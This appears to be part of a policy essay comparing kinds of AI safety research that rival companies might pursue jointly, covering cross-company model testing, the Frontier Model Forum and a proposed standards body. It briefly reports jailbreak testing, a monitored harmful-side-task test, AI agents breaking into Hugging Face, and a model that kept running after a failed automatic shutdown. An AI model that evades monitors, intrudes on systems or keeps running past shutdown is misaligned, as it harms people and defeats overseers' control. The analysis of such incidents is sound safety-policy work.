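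OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up.

The results don't support a ranking of the two companies. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the simulated tools in about 6 percent of conversations. OpenAI reused some attacks that people had designed against its own models, and these could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's errors.

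CAMP's members designed a single set of tests together, but in this exercise each company used its own throughout. The exercise produced no common procedure that a third company could apply. The results also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results were published.

The companies drew somewhat different lessons. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought more standard software would help. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because the exercises take a lot of organizing and work best with people who know the other company's models. They prefer to release test materials for anyone to use, which makes more sense for software and methods than for test questions that need to stay secret.

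The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had negotiated a second round of testing. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, they worked early that year on a binding contract to test each other's commercial models without keeping the other's data. SBS's account doesn't make clear whether they concluded it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, while Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the negotiations as still under way in September. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Testing before release would catch dangers sooner but reveal more to competitors.

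### The Frontier Model Forum and the plans of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum covers more subjects than the 2025 exercise did. Its website lists working groups on biological risks, cyber risks, security and companies' safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate those models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum's staff had spent about a year settling the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

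The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but this is the Forum's account of its own work, and outsiders have little to check it against. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. If so, they cooperated partly to protect their business from foreign rivals, as the Detroit carmakers did when they formed USCAR.

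The same three companies want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to 李's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. The article adds that the planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing center.

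The White House reportedly told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, which would leave SAFA without the kind of government partner CAMP had. SAFA would also start without Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

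In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings of danger and develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how to enforce the promises. Both SAFA and the Paris call mainly concern standards and oversight, so neither would by itself put researchers from rival companies to work on the same experiment.

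### Six kinds of research compared

The grid below shows whether six kinds of AI safety research meet five of the conditions that helped the carmakers. "Yes" means the research largely meets the condition. A convener counts as available if an organization already brings companies together on the subject or could require them to take part, even if it has no funding comparable to CAMP's.

| | Agreed measure | Separable | Little capability gain | Outlasts the project | Convener available |
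|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verification tools | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Training methods for safer behavior | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

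The marks are judgments, and someone with inside knowledge of the companies might change several of them. The marks for interpretability and training methods are based on the least evidence, because Bucknall and colleagues did not rate either topic.

Companies could agree on a common test procedure, but they still wouldn't know whether a better score means less real-world harm. Test methods are separable, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without looking inside them. Techniques for getting a model's best performance could help a rival, so test methods score lower on capability. Individual tasks soon become too easy, but a good way of checking graders should last longer. The Forum or the UK AI Security Institute could convene the work.

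Incident reporting means telling an authority what went wrong. Companies have no common definition of an incident, and a company that looks harder will find more, so the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Companies could easily share a reporting form, but the records are more sensitive because they can reveal how a system works. A neutral manager like the one carmakers use in PARTS could limit who sees them. Reports do little to make models more capable, and old failures remain worth studying.

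There are also enough bodies to receive the reports. The EU and California already require them, and Australia announced on November 10, 2026, that it would pass a law requiring rapid notification and create a regulator to enforce its new rules. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement did not limit how officials could use what companies report. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it may disclose as little as it can. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer protections for companies that share information.

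Verification tools have the clearest measure of success, because researchers can feed a tool false claims and count how many it accepts. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after their first stage of training. It proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone could judge the pace of progress, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #196*. Rivals would want to confirm such figures without seeing the models, which is a possible use for verification tools. A mathematical check on a calculation could reveal little else, but checks on hardware may require access to chips and data centers, so the mark for separability is "partly." Neither kind of check makes a model more capable. The mathematical methods should also still work when models change, although today's methods are immature. SAFA might convene the work if it starts certifying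 auditors.

Research on securing model weights would suit such a consortium best overall. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the methods of protecting them don't depend on what the model has learned. Companies would keep their own defenses secret and share only general standards and designs, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend. Such standards can last a long time. For example, the international requirements for cryptographic equipment that they cite date from 2012. The Forum already has a working group on security. Security is harder to measure. Companies can hire people to attempt a theft, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

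Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal calculations to find out why it behaves as it does. They can test a method by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the method finds it, but this doesn't show how many unplanted faults the method would miss. They also need the model's weights, which frontier companies are unlikely to give to a rival. Learning why a model fails may also show how to improve it. A description of one model's internals probably won't apply to the next model, though the method used to produce it may.

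Training methods suit such a consortium least. Safety scores are often unreliable or, as Ren and colleagues found, closely tied to capability, and a method like training on human feedback changes the whole model and also makes it more useful. Such a method can stay in use for years, but each new model must be trained and checked again. The UK institute's Alignment Project comes closest to being a convener for both interpretability and training research, but it doesn't bring rival companies' own teams together.

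### The cost of choosing what is easy to share

A consortium that followed the grid would begin with weight security, verification and incident reporting. All three are worth doing, but none would show how to train a model that reliably does what people intend, even when it could get away with doing something else. Securing a dangerous model's weights, for example, prevents theft but doesn't make the model any less dangerous when its owner uses it.

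Fladgate describes an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an automatic shutdown failed and a model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand. A common reporting form would help other companies learn from such a failure, but it would not show them how to train a model that stays within its limits in the first place.

CAMP also chose separable projects and did no work on body structure. This did little harm, because federal standards required every carmaker to protect people in a crash whether or not it did joint research. An American AI consortium would have no such standards to cover what it left out.

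People may also mistake the easy projects for the whole job. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating another organization. A consortium busy with reporting forms could unintentionally give the impression that it is doing the whole job. But the easier work can also support the harder work. Pooled incident reports could show which training failures are common, and verification tools could let companies rely on each other's promises about training they cannot observe.

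### Why attempt the harder research together?

Training methods are likely to leak eventually, as human feedback did, so a company that shares one may give up a lead of months rather than years. Even a lead of months is very valuable in this market, so the argument for sharing is more persuasive for methods that bring no commercial advantage.

Sharing failed methods, which companies seldom publish, would be a good place to start. Telling rivals about a failure would save them from repeating it and reveal less about a company's products than sharing a success.

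The partners could also test a promising method without exchanging models. Each would privately apply it to its own model, then report the changes in harmful behavior and general ability to a neutral body. With so few companies, even an average could reveal individual results, so the body would do better to publish only whether the method worked for all of them.

Some research on untrustworthy models is separable too. Bucknall and colleagues think testing the systems that supervise a model carries less risk than testing the model itself. A starting point could be a test from Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise, in which a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one while another model monitored it for signs of the harmful one. Companies could use a common set of such tasks to compare their monitors without revealing how they train their best models. Better monitors could prevent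 some of the damage an untrustworthy model might do, though they would not make the model itself trustworthy.

Bowman and colleagues also argue that no single team can explore every useful idea for testing how a model behaves in high-stakes situations. Probably no single team can explore all the ways training can go wrong either, and a company will have trouble noticing an assumption that all its researchers share.

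An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that companies could share sensitive safety research privately through the Forum. Their lawyers might let them show a rival something they would never publish. But smaller developers and outside scientists would get nothing, which would strengthen antitrust officials' suspicion that the leading companies want to keep newcomers out. The companies could partly answer that objection by agreeing at the start to publish everything after a fixed delay, except details that would help someone cause serious harm.
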